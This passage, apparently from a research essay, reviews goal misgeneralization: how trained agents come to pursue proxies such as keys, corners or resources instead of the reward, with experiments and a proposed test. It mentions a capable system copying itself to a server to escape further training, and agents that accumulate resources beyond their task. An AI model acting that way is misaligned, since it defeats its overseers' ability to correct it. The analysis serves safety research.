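People today know about genes, but very few try to leave as many copies of them as possible. Some decide not to have children, an example Hubinger and colleagues mention. This shows that an agent can learn what selected its goals and keep those goals anyway. But people learned about genes long after their drives evolved, and natural selection has had only a few generations to favour anyone who acts on that knowledge. By contrast, a language model usually learns about reward in pretraining, before developers train it with reward, so the later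 training can strengthen any tendency to use that knowledge from the start.

Training can also correct a model far more often than evolution can correct a species. Selection acts on one result per lifetime, while developers can score thousands of answers between one update and the next. If a proxy fails in some of those answers, training may correct it within the same run, but it can't respond to failures in situations that never come up during training.

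Part of the stubbed-toe example does carry over to trained models. The child lacks a concept of fitness, but even with one, it would still have to trace a small injury through twenty years of consequences. A model that knows exactly what a grader rewards may face the same problem when its score depends on the distant results of many small choices, but not when it answers a mathematics question that the grader marks as soon as it finishes. The comparison with evolution therefore supports the efficiency argument most for long tasks with late rewards, and much less for short tasks where the model can easily tell what will count as correct.

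## How a cheap proxy becomes a different goal

A policy can save computation by following a proxy and still have reward as its final goal. The delivery agent that plans to the fuel station and then on to the customer saves most of its computation this way, yet it gives up on the station when the road is closed. For a policy to keep pursuing a proxy competently where it no longer earns reward, four more things have to be true:

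1. The proxy and the reward come apart in situations the policy meets after training.
2. The policy remains competent in those situations.
3. Nothing prompts it to work out again whether the proxy is worth pursuing.
4. Later training does not correct it.

A capable planner may cause its proxy to diverge from the reward. The forum post *Reward Function Design* discusses agents that judge their plans by a learned value function rather than by the reward. Training makes this function approximate the reward, but the two will differ in unfamiliar situations, and inventive plans tend to lead there. For example, a delivery agent that sticks to roads it knows may never find fuel useless, but one that considers buying every fuel station in the region has gone well beyond anything it was scored on in training.

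More competence doesn't necessarily help. Ngo's revised version describes a policy that uses one model to predict the outcomes of its actions and another to predict the reward. If the reward model is systematically biased, a better outcome model makes the policy better at planning for the wrong goal.

A policy usually doesn't observe its reward, so any cue has to come from something it does observe, such as a lamp that stays dark.

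Later training may come too late to correct a proxy goal, or may change it too little. Ngo mentions an agent that kept learning but cut down every tree before it learned to leave some to regrow. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) ran maze experiments and found that preferences from a first stage of training could persist through a second stage that rewarded something else.

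### What each lamp agent needs

The agent with a reflex to press buttons lacks competence, since a closed door stops it. It may still waste effort or do damage, but only in situations that trigger the reflex.

An agent that aims at reward and has stored "get to the button" as a subgoal needs something to prompt it to drop that subgoal when the button stops working. A dark lamp is enough if the agent can see it. If the lamp is in another room, the agent may open doors and climb stairs to reach a button that no longer works, just as an agent whose goal is button presses would. But if somebody tells it that the wire is broken, it will stop, while the other agent will keep going.

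The agent that counts presses will press a button even if it knows the button no longer lights the lamp, because it ranks its plans without considering the lamp. Its behaviour stays in line with the reward only if the buttons keep working or further training corrects it.

The forum post *Instrumental Goals Are a Different and Friendlier Kind of Thing than Terminal Goals* describes someone whose only final goal is to bake a chocolate cake, and who has run out of cocoa. This person wants cocoa only for the cake, so melting the oven to get some would make no sense. Somebody who wanted cocoa for its own sake would have no reason to spare the oven. An agent that pursues a stored subgoal without checking what it is for may also lack this restraint, but unlike an agent with a different final goal, it can recover the restraint by thinking.

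### How two goals can earn the same score

Suppose each press lights the lamp ten seconds later, for one second, and an agent has time for 20 presses in an episode. One agent ranks its plans by the number of presses and another by seconds of light. Since every press produces one second of light, the two agents rank all plans the same way, including plans neither would choose. Both press 20 times and earn a reward of 20. Training based only on their actions and scores therefore can't distinguish between them.

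Adding some episodes with a broken wire may not tell the two agents apart. If the button is the only way to light the lamp, both agents score zero in those episodes whatever they do, so pressing the dead button doesn't lower an agent's score even though the proxy no longer matches the reward.

Suppose there is also a cord that lights the lamp even when the wire to the button is broken. In episodes with a broken wire, the agent that aims at light can pull the cord 20 times and earn 20, while the one that counts presses stays at the button and earns nothing. Training can now correct the second agent if these episodes are common enough to matter. If they make up one in a thousand, the agent that counts presses averages 19.98, compared with 20 for the agent that aims at light.

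A proxy's effect on training depends on how often it leads the policy to pass up something better, and on how much the policy loses by doing so. The number of situations in which the proxy merely fails is a poor measure of this effect.

### Goals that are useful almost everywhere

Pressing the lamp's button earns reward in one small environment, but an AI system trained on many kinds of task would quickly learn that buttons are often irrelevant. Ngo accepts that a wider range of tasks removes many accidental correlations of this kind. But it removes few of the correlations between reward and resources such as money, tools or computing power, because so many tasks require them. Acquiring resources is therefore a strong candidate for a learned goal.

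Suppose training covers 100 kinds of task, and 70 of them require the policy to obtain some resource before it can do anything else. A preference for pressing buttons might help with two. Training would reinforce a general preference for resources in 35 times as many kinds of task, and a system that stored this preference once could use it in all 70.

Using a proxy also saves a lot of computation. Ngo cites a 2021 paper by Turner and colleagues, who define the *power* of a state as its average value across a wide range of reward functions. They prove that, in many environments, the best policies for randomly chosen reward functions tend to move towards states with high power. A policy that has stored which states are powerful can move towards them before working out what its current task will reward.

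In this form, though, the result is about agents that move towards powerful states in order to reach some other goal, and such agents will spend their resources to reach it. A delivery agent that only collected fuel would never deliver anything, and ordinary training would correct it quickly. Acquiring resources is therefore unlikely to become a policy's only goal unless finishing tasks is also the best way to get more resources, as it is for someone who works only for money.

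Collecting fuel could more easily become one goal among several. Suppose every delivery takes ten litres of fuel and the agent has time left over at the end of each training episode. Filling its tank after the last delivery doesn't change its reward, so training doesn't discourage it. "Collect fuel" may also be simpler to store than "collect fuel until there is enough for today's deliveries". Ngo makes a similar point about goals with few restrictions in general. After training, the agent might run for months without a break, and the spare time that was harmless in training would let it keep collecting fuel.

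To detect a goal like this, observers would have to find a case where more resources wouldn't help with any of the system's other goals. There may be few such cases for a system with long-term goals.

### The intended goal can be cheap too

The same reasoning supports the goals designers want. If the reward is accurate, nothing correlates with it better than the outcome it is meant to measure. A policy that tries to deliver packages will earn reward in every episode where delivery is possible, including those where fuel is useless.

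The delivery agent can also pursue the intended goal, delivering packages, without reasoning about reward. It only has to represent customers and packages, which it needs to do anyway, whereas aiming at reward would require it to consider who scores deliveries and what they count. Pursuing the intended goal therefore saves much of the same computation as pursuing a proxy would. The efficiency argument gives a reason to expect goals other than reward, but it doesn't imply that those goals will be bad.

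Fuel keeps an advantage over delivery as a goal only when the fuel is closer than the delivery point. An agent whose goal is fuel can then stop planning at the station, while an agent whose goal is delivery has to plan the rest of the trip or rely on a stored estimate of the value of reaching the station.

Intended goals can also carry over well to new situations. Ngo's example is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English and that also followed them in French. Following instructions in any language may be the simpler goal to represent, in which case a bias towards simplicity would have helped.

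A policy may learn intended goals and proxies together. Ngo imagines one that values both honesty and making as much money as possible. If its notion of honesty differs even slightly from ours, a wide enough search for ways to make money will probably find some that it considers honest and we don't. The policy wouldn't solve this just by understanding what people meant by honesty, because the training algorithm selects its goals and it has no particular reason to replace them with better ones.

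### Why rare exceptions may leave a proxy in place

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) works out how rare the exceptions must be for training to leave a proxy goal uncorrected. In the paper, a *level* is one possible set-up of an environment. In the main example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. The true goal rewards reaching the cheese, and the proxy goal rewards reaching the corner.

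They classify levels by what happens to a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly:

- A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best by the proxy is also best by the true goal.
- A level is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is best by the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return by the true goal.

Return here means the discounted total of rewards, scaled between 0 and 1. A broken wire leaves the lamp's level non-distinguishing until somebody installs the cord. The definitions deliberately treat the two goals differently because the concern is whether training penalises pursuing the proxy, not the other way round.

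Let a be the share of C-distinguishing levels in training and b their share after training, with all other levels non-distinguishing. The danger arises when a is close to 0 and b is close to 1. Because training time is limited, standard reinforcement learning usually only approximately maximizes the average return over the training levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues model this with a tolerance ε: training may produce any policy whose average return is within ε of the best.

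They prove that if a is no larger than ε, at least one policy within the tolerance pursues the proxy perfectly after training, and its return on the true goal is more than b × C below the best possible. This is because a mouse that always goes to the corner loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average training loss is at most a.

Suppose that ε is 0.01, C is 0.8, and 0.5% of training levels are distinguishing. The mouse then loses at most 0.005 in training, which is half the tolerance. If 90% of levels are distinguishing after training, it loses more than 0.72. A mouse that lost more than 0.8 on every distinguishing level would exceed the tolerance once those levels made up 1.25% of training levels.

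The proof shows that training could end with such a policy, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they do not model which of the tolerated policies training would favour. According to the efficiency argument, even a weak pressure to save computation might decide between two policies that both fall within the tolerance.

### Training on the worst cases

The *regret* of a policy on a level is the best possible return on that level minus the return the policy gets. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose replacing the average with *minimax expected regret*:

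minimize over policies [ maximum over distributions of levels of the policy's expected regret ]

One can think of this as a contest in which an adversary, another algorithm, picks the training levels. It looks for the levels where the trained policy falls furthest short. If the mouse always goes to the corner, the adversary will choose levels with the cheese elsewhere, and the mouse's expected regret rises above 0.8.

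The guarantee follows from the basic version of the theory, in which the policy observes which level it is in. Some policy therefore acts optimally, with zero regret, on every level. Any policy within ε of this ideal has an expected regret of at most ε on any distribution the adversary picks, including the levels it meets after training, however rare those were in the original training levels. If the policy can't observe everything about its level, the bound must include the regret that no single policy could avoid. The bound also loosens in proportion if the adversary misses the worst levels.

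With this method, a proxy still saves just as much computation, but exceptions come up more often in training. For the delivery agent, the adversary would close the road in a large share of training episodes, so a policy with a fallback would easily beat one that always heads for fuel.

This approach depends heavily on two assumptions. First, the distinguishing levels must be available for training, perhaps through a simulator, although nobody has to know in advance which levels they are or what the proxy is. Second, the reward must be accurate on those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in these unusual cases, and an adversary that sought out levels with faulty rewards would make the problem worse.

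### Tests in three grid worlds

To test the theory, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three sets of randomly generated mazes. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and included 0% and 100% for comparison. They tested the policies only on distinguishing levels. The standard method, *domain randomization*, draws its training levels from a fixed distribution.

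| Maze | True goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that domain randomization needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Below these shares, the policies still scored well on ordinary levels and when measured by the proxy, so they had not simply become incompetent. Training for much longer helped only slightly in the dish maze.

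The regret-based methods needed fewer distinguishing levels. One stores levels where it estimates that the policy has high regret, then trains the policy on them. Another, called ACCEL, also randomly edits its stored levels to make similar ones. In the corner maze, every regret-based method tested was robust when distinguishing levels made up 1% of the underlying distribution, and some were robust at lower shares.

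The methods' performance depended on how they estimated regret, which requires knowing the best possible return on a level. The practical estimate uses the highest return the agent has achieved on that level. The other estimate comes from solving each maze exactly with a graph algorithm. ACCEL with exact solutions was robust in all three environments at every share above zero, even one in 100,000. But designers can rarely calculate the best possible result for a realistic task, so this version mainly indicates what better estimates could achieve.

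The practical estimate of regret was badly inaccurate in keys and chests. Chests are scarce on the distinguishing levels, and an agent is unlikely to achieve a high return by chance. Suppose the best possible return on a level is 3 but the agent has never got more than 1. A policy that now gets 1 every time has an estimated regret of 0 and a true regret of 2, so the adversary discards a level it should keep. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization. Its greater freedom to choose levels seems to have made it more vulnerable to errors in the estimate.

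The adversary also has to come across distinguishing levels before it can train on them. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so it could not find any when the share of distinguishing levels was zero. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that could move the cheese out of place, ACCEL was able to prevent goal misgeneralization even with a starting share of zero.

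They hope that more capable AI systems will make better adversaries. It seems plausible that such systems would be better at finding rare situations, but it is less clear how they would make the reward more accurate in those situations. The method relies on the reward already being accurate there.

### When the reward function treats a means as an end

Marklund and colleagues give an example with an ordinary state, a means and an end. Their result concerns reward functions that mix people's means with their ends, not policies that acquire proxies, although the example resembles that case.

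Let q be the chance of getting from the ordinary state to the means at each step, and suppose that q is 0.01 and the end is worth M = 1,000. An agent that always moves on spends about 98% of its time in the ordinary state and just under 1% in each of the others. Its average reward per step is

q(M − 1) / (1 + 2q) = 9.79

The *value* of a state is how much reward the agent can expect from there on, compared with this average. Only differences between values matter, so we can set the ordinary state's value to 0. The means then has a value of 979.4, almost as high as the end's, because the end is only one step away.

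Marklund and colleagues say that a reward function *conflates* reward and value if, apart from its scale and a constant, it equals

(1 − w) × true reward + w × value

where w is the degree of conflation. Even 2% is enough here:

| State | True reward | Value | Mixture with w = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Means | −1 | 979.4 | 18.6 |
| End | 1,000 | 990.2 | 999.8 |

Under the mixed reward, an agent that keeps moving earns an average of about 10.0 per step, while one that stays at the means earns 18.6. The best policy is therefore to stay, even though staying earns −1 per step by the true reward. Staying becomes the best policy once w exceeds about 1.1%. If M is very large, this threshold is roughly equal to q, so a smaller error is enough to make staying the best policy when the ordinary state is harder to leave.

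Under the mixture, the agent receives the value of the means as reward at every step it spends there. But the means has that value because it leads to the end, which an agent that stays never reaches. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem by subtracting the reward when the agent leaves.

Such mixtures can arise when people compare short pieces of behaviour and an algorithm infers a reward function from their choices, which is a common way of learning rewards. The algorithm assumes that people judge each piece by the rewards within it. If they also consider where it leaves the agent, the learned reward includes value too. Marklund and colleagues prove that, given unlimited comparisons between single steps from the same state, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. In the example, that corresponds to a w of 100%, and the agent gets stuck at the means for any M above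 about 1.01. Longer pieces of behaviour produce a mixture of reward and value.

Marklund and colleagues expect trouble when the outcomes people want are hard to revisit but a useful step towards them is easy to repeat. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent that learned from human feedback climbed a ladder towards a key and stayed on the top rung. The learned reward was high there, while completing the level, which requires the key, would have ended the game. Similarly, a hypothetical AI therapist might keep getting a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute at a time and never build up to a cure, after which it could earn no more reward. These cases fit the pattern only loosely. The theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues think their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings.

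With the correct reward, the agent would lose 1 for every step it stayed at the means, so ordinary training would discourage staying there. A policy could acquire a lasting preference for the means only if training gave it little chance to stay, for instance because the means always led straight to the end. As with counting presses and wanting light, preferring the means and preferring the end would then produce the same behaviour until somebody gave the agent a way to stay at the means. DeepMind (2022) describes this kind of failure when it points out that goal misgeneralization can occur even when designers specify the reward correctly. Removing people's means from the reward function would prevent the failure in the three-state example, but it would do nothing about a preference that the policy had picked up on its own.

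## Experiments on the goals that trained agents learn

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reported the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in trained agents. They used Procgen, a set of video games with automatically generated levels, and usually trained each agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. With that much variety, the agents learned to navigate levels they had never seen. Langosco and colleagues then changed how the levels were arranged and observed what the agents pursued.

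### Keys and chests

In one game, the agent moves through a maze with keys and chests. Opening a chest earns a reward and uses up a key, while picking up a key earns nothing. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Occasionally it tried to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner, and spent the rest of the episode on this, leaving chests unopened. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible and sometimes visiting chests.

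Of the experiments by Langosco and colleagues, this one is the closest to the efficiency argument, because keys are a means to the reward. But pursuing keys saved the agent very little computation. To know when to stop collecting them, it only had to compare the keys it held with the chests that were left, which is a small task next to finding a way through a maze. Langosco and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the agent learned to pursue keys because they are a less sparse goal than chests. A less sparse goal would be easier to learn because it gives the agent something to aim at more often, whether or not it saves computation afterwards.

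Training also gave the agent no reason to leave a key behind. Even if some training mazes had contained surplus keys, training might have only weakly discouraged the agent from collecting them. The discount factor was 0.999, so a 100-step detour would have reduced the value of the next chest by only about 10%.

### Coins and the end of the level

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level full of obstacles and enemies. Reaching a coin earns 10 points and ends the episode. During training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end.

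Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a simple script that kept moving or jumping to the right. The researchers think the agent did slightly better only because it had learned to avoid enemies and lava. In one level, the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

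Langosco and colleagues found that when they placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent ran past it much less often. Doing so in a larger share of levels reduced the failure further.

Running right saves some computation because the agent doesn't have to locate the coin. An agent that always runs right picks up more than half of the randomly placed coins by accident, so when 2% of levels have them, ignoring the coin loses only about 1% of the reward. In the experiment, that loss was enough to change most of the agent's behaviour, so the saved computation was probably worth less than roughly 1% of the reward.

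Armstrong and colleagues also tested their own method. Their agent first explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward. The method then produced two guesses about what had earned reward in training, one that matched getting the coin and one that matched reaching the right-hand end. When a person chose the correct guess and the agent trained on it, the agent got 71.70% of the coins. Without that choice, an agent that pursued the average of both guesses got 65.42%. The method is proprietary and its developers ran the test, so these results need independent confirmation. They still illustrate that the training levels were compatible with both goals, as in the mazes with red doors.

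Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's value function. Training uses this function to evaluate the policy's actions, but the policy doesn't use it to choose them. The value function gave high values to positions near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. In a modified game where the agent could pass through the end wall, the values were highest just before the wall. The agent nevertheless went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it got there, so the policy was not simply following the value function used to train it.

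### Mazes with cheese, lines and gems

Langosco and colleagues trained another agent in mazes where a piece of cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese at a random spot within a region around that corner, and varied the size of the region from 1 to 16. The agents continued to rely on location until the region was quite large.

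Going to the corner no longer reliably led the agent to the cheese in these mazes, but it usually brought the agent close. An agent could go there first and then look around without losing much reward. In CoinRun, the random coins could be anywhere the agent could reach. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that exceptions correct a proxy more effectively when they are far from the places where the proxy works.

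In a different maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Neither object had a fixed position. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to it. It preferred to match the colour rather than the shape, although nothing in its training favoured colour.

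Saving computation probably doesn't explain this choice, since both features were visible in the image and neither required a long chain of reasoning to connect it to the reward. Langosco and colleagues attribute such choices to *inductive biases*, tendencies of a network or training method to learn some patterns rather than others that fit the data equally well.

### Goals and reflexes

An agent that keeps running right and jumping over obstacles might be pursuing a goal, or it might only have a set of reflexes. To distinguish the two, Langosco and colleagues compare the probability of the agent's path if it is pursuing some goal and if it is only reacting to whatever is in front of it. They say an agent shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in a new environment and its path is more probable, on average, under the assumption that it has a goal.

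One test of the definition used a 20-by-20 grid. A path from a random starting point to the place where the goal used to be was about eight million times more probable if the agent had a goal than if it had none. For a policy that had memorized one route and moved at random elsewhere, the probability of having a goal was only 6.74%.

A script generated these paths, so the check shows only that the definition works on clear cases. It doesn't show that the game-playing agents meet the definition. Langosco and colleagues note that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. Among the lamp agents, the definition could distinguish the one with a reflex from the other two, but it might not distinguish those two from each other.

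### The agent that felled its forest

These agents had stopped learning before the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, describes the tree-cutting agent that Ngo mentions, which kept learning throughout its life. It was rewarded for chopping down trees and learned to chop them as fast as possible, until none were left. The trees eventually grew back and the agent recovered, but if they had been unable to grow back, the damage would have been permanent.

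The forum post *more examples of goal misgeneralization* explains why continued learning didn't prevent this. At every step, whatever the agent does next is a test of what it learned from its experience so far. While it chops slowly, every additional tree adds to its reward. This holds until the agent becomes good enough to chop trees faster than they regrow, a situation it has not met before. The post adds that a more capable system might prevent further correction, for example by running a copy of itself on a server where training can't change it.

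This case fits the efficiency argument better than CoinRun does. Working out how many trees to leave requires predicting regrowth over a long period, while "chop the nearest tree" requires almost no prediction. But an agent that has never run out of trees also has no evidence about what happens when it does. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the agent learned the simpler rule because predicting regrowth takes more computation or because it lacked the information to predict it.

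### Preferences after one or two stages of training

Each of these experiments tested a few combinations of a goal and a proxy. Brown and Young trained agents on many more combinations to predict an agent's preferences from its training. Their mazes had eight squares on each side and contained an object with one of three colours and one of four shapes. Reaching the object gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, and each step that did not reach it gave a penalty of 0.1.

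Twelve agents each trained on one object. Copies of each agent then trained on a second object, which was red or black, giving 96 agents with two stages of training. The main analysis covers these 108 agents. A model of how preferences develop also includes agents that trained with a second, worthless object in the maze, for a total of 298.

Every test maze contained two objects. Brown and Young added one colour and two shapes that no agent had trained on as a goal, which gave 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair.

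Nothing in training required an agent to have consistent preferences between these objects. To find out whether it did, Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. The probability that the agent chooses object A over object B is then

1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B)/400))

A lead of 200 points, for example, corresponds to choosing A about 76% of the time. Scores calculated from three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, averaged over the full set of agents and excluding pairs where the agent chose both objects almost equally often. The agents' choices were therefore fairly coherent, though an agent with a simple reflex to approach anything red could also pass this test.

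Shape tended to influence these choices more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. Langosco and colleagues' agent favoured colour over shape, so which feature matters more seems to depend on the images and the network.

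Agents often kept their early goals after later training. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, compared with an agent trained only on the red cross. The other agents trained in two stages showed the same pattern.

When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it much less about the new feature. For example, an agent that had learned to go for a red object of another shape and then trained on a red cross learned only a weak preference for crosses. Reversing the two stages could therefore change the agent's final preferences considerably.

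### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young explain these results with a model they call *latent policy gradients*. It represents an agent by ten numbers instead of the network's 4.8 million parameters, and simulates how training would change them. Together, the ten numbers determine a value v for each object. If an object is alone in the maze, the model predicts that the agent reaches it with probability

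e^v / (1 + e^v)

Simulated training on an object g raises its value until it settles at 1/τ, where τ is a constant estimated from the data. If no other object is present and training runs to completion, their equations imply that the value of any object x changes as follows:

new v(x) = old v(x) + [1/τ − old v(g)] × k(x, g) / k(g, g)

Here k measures how similarly the network treats two objects. The term in brackets is how much the agent still has to learn about g. Every other object gains or loses value in proportion to its similarity to g.

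Brown and Young's estimates put 1/τ at about 1.43. If we set all values to zero at the start, which is a simplification, their estimates of similarity give these values for the agent with two goals:

| | Value of blue diamond | Value of red cross |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 |
| After training on the blue diamond | 1.43 | −0.17 |
| After further training on the red cross | 1.30 | 1.43 |

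The blue diamond keeps about 91% of its value because the network represents it as nearly unrelated to the red cross, so training on one barely affects the other. An early goal can persist simply because later training does nothing to remove it.

The formula also accounts for the weak preference for crosses. If the agent trains on a red diamond first, the value of a red cross rises to 0.60 before the agent has trained on one. That leaves only 0.83 to learn instead of 1.43, so training on the red cross changes the agent 58% as much as it would have without the earlier stage. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals *blocking*. An animal learns little about a new signal if an old one already predicts the reward. This suggests that once a proxy earns most of the reward, little error remains from which an agent could learn a more accurate goal.

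Brown and Young compared the model with simpler versions to see which parts mattered. The loss in the table measures how far the predictions are from the agents' actual choices, so lower is better.

| Model | Loss on all agents | Loss on two-stage agents, after fitting to one-stage agents only | Preferred object predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 | 87.71% |
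| Ignoring the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 | 87.10% |
| Using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 | 77.28% |
| Random guessing | 0.368 | 0.378 | – |

No model that adds up separate values for colour and shape could reach a loss below 0.125, so the full model achieves about 89% of the possible improvement over guessing. It also predicts two-stage agents fairly well after seeing only one-stage agents. A model that uses only the last stage does much worse, which confirms that earlier training matters. The order of the stages has a real effect but explains little of the overall variation.

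Each agent came from a single training run, and all used the same kind of network in similar mazes. Brown and Young also note that much longer training might weaken the effects of early goals and conspicuous features. Following "red" or "cross" spares an agent little calculation about reward, as in the earlier maze with lines and gems. The model predicts the agents' goals fairly accurately without including computation.

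### A planner inside a Sokoban network

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines the internals of a network trained to play Sokoban to find out whether it plans. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The network learned from reward alone, over two billion steps, and nobody programmed a planning procedure into it.

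Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent stores its intended moves in what they call *path channels*. Each channel is a map of the puzzle, and most represent moves in a single direction. A high value at a square in a "right" channel means that when a box or the player reaches that square, it should go right. Some channels hold moves for roughly the next ten steps, while others hold moves further ahead.

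The network builds a plan roughly like this:

1. It marks possible moves next to the boxes, the targets and the player.
2. It extends these marks square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until the paths meet.
3. When a path runs into a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases it, which lets the network try another route.
4. If several routes remain for the same box, the strongest suppresses the others.

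To check that the network uses these channels, Taufeeque and colleagues repeatedly erased what 59 of them had stored from earlier steps. This reduced the share of puzzles it solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 path channels chosen at random. They could also make the network take a different action of their choosing 88.1% of the time by changing the values in the channels that store moves. They found the same main structures in four other networks they had trained separately.

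They conclude that the network is a learned optimizer. This is good evidence that ordinary training can produce one, at least when the game rewards planning and the network has the capacity to plan.

The network's ranking of plans doesn't quite match their ranking by reward. Each step in Sokoban reduces the reward by 0.1, so a shorter route earns more. The path channels don't represent the length of a route, but the network usually takes the shorter one because a shorter path connects a box with its target sooner, and the network tends to choose the path that connects first.

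To separate the effect of a route's length from that of how soon it connects to the target, Taufeeque and colleagues put two partly finished routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and one 7. The network chose the longer route when both needed two more squares to reach the target, but chose the shorter route when the longer one needed three more and the shorter one still needed two.

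This looks like the pre-computation that the efficiency argument describes. Training has left the network with a rule, "take the path that connects first", that normally favours the route with the lower total step penalty without calculating that total. Taufeeque and colleagues think the network probably counts the squares on its planned path elsewhere, to estimate its future reward. If so, it already calculates something close to the total penalty but doesn't use it to choose between routes. The experiment doesn't show whether using it would have taken too much computation or whether the simpler rule worked well enough. In normal play, both methods usually pick the same route, so training would have had little to correct.

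The network also favors plans that continue in a straight line, because the connections that extend a path straight ahead are stronger than those that turn a corner. Moving the player by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle sometimes makes the network choose a different plan that is no better, and Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain why. A planner can therefore rely on heuristics at several points in its search.

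It is less clear how much language models plan. Taufeeque and colleagues mention studies in which language models seemed to predict words well ahead of the current one, for example when writing poetry. But language models also do basic arithmetic with collections of stored patterns and get stuck on partial strategies in Nim, so the same kind of system can plan in one task and rely on shortcuts in another. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents that appear to reason are optimizing a goal internally.

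### How to test whether cost is the reason

These experiments vary how reliably a proxy correlates with reward, which features are easy to notice and what the agent learned earlier. None varies how much computation an agent needs to work out what earns reward. They therefore show that trained agents can pursue proxies, but not that they do so because proxies save computation.

A direct test would keep the proxy equally reliable for every agent and change only how hard it is to work out the reward. Suppose a maze contains a gold box and a silver box, and only one holds a reward. A panel on the wall shows a set of numbered slots. The agent starts by reading a marked slot, which gives the number of another slot, and so on until the last slot, which shows which box holds the reward. In 98% of the training mazes, the reward is in the gold box.

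Going straight for gold then earns the reward in 98% of mazes, however long the chain is. The panel can always have the same number of slots, so that it looks equally complicated whether the chain has two links or thirty-two. Nothing else in the maze should indicate when silver is right, since an agent could otherwise learn an exception that takes little computation.

If each link takes one step of internal computation and the designer charges 0.002 for it, an agent that follows the chain without mistakes gets these average scores:

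| Links in the chain | Score from following the chain | Score from always choosing gold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.980 |
| 8 | 0.984 | 0.980 |
| 12 | 0.976 | 0.980 |
| 32 | 0.936 | 0.980 |

Following the chain is more efficient than going for gold if the chain has fewer than ten links, and less efficient if it has more. The difference is too small near ten links to expect a sharp change in behaviour, but agents trained with two links should behave differently from agents trained with thirty-two. After training, the experimenter would test all the agents in mazes where silver is right and record how many still go to the gold box. If agents go for gold only because it was associated with reward, the length of the chain should make no difference.

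A long chain could also push agents towards gold because it is hard to learn to follow, or because they make mistakes along the way. To test for this, half of the training mazes could contain a green and a white box instead, each correct half the time. Agents would have to follow the chain in those mazes to do better than chance. If an agent reliably follows long chains there but ignores them when it sees gold, it can work out the reward but doesn't.

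The experimenter would also need to train a comparison group with no penalty for computation and plenty of internal steps before each move. If long chains made those agents seek gold as often as the first group, saving computation would not be the reason. Swapping the roles of gold and silver for half the agents would rule out a preference for one colour.

Such an experiment could also help show what kind of goal the agents had acquired. Suppose that in some of the green and white mazes, a lamp lights up beside the correct box, so that the agent learns what the lamp means. In the test, the lamp would light up beside the silver box. An agent that had stored "go to gold" only as a subgoal could use the lamp to find the reward with almost no computation, and should go to the silver box. An agent for which gold had become a goal in itself would still go to the gold box. An agent acting out of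 habit, like the overtrained rats, might also go to the gold box, but it should do worse than the agent with gold as a goal if reaching the box required a new plan, such as moving an unfamiliar obstacle.

Testing five chain lengths, each with and without a penalty for computation, would require 100 agents if ten were trained for each combination. Brown and Young trained almost three times as many, though their agents did not have to follow chains.

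## Whether capable systems work out the reward anyway

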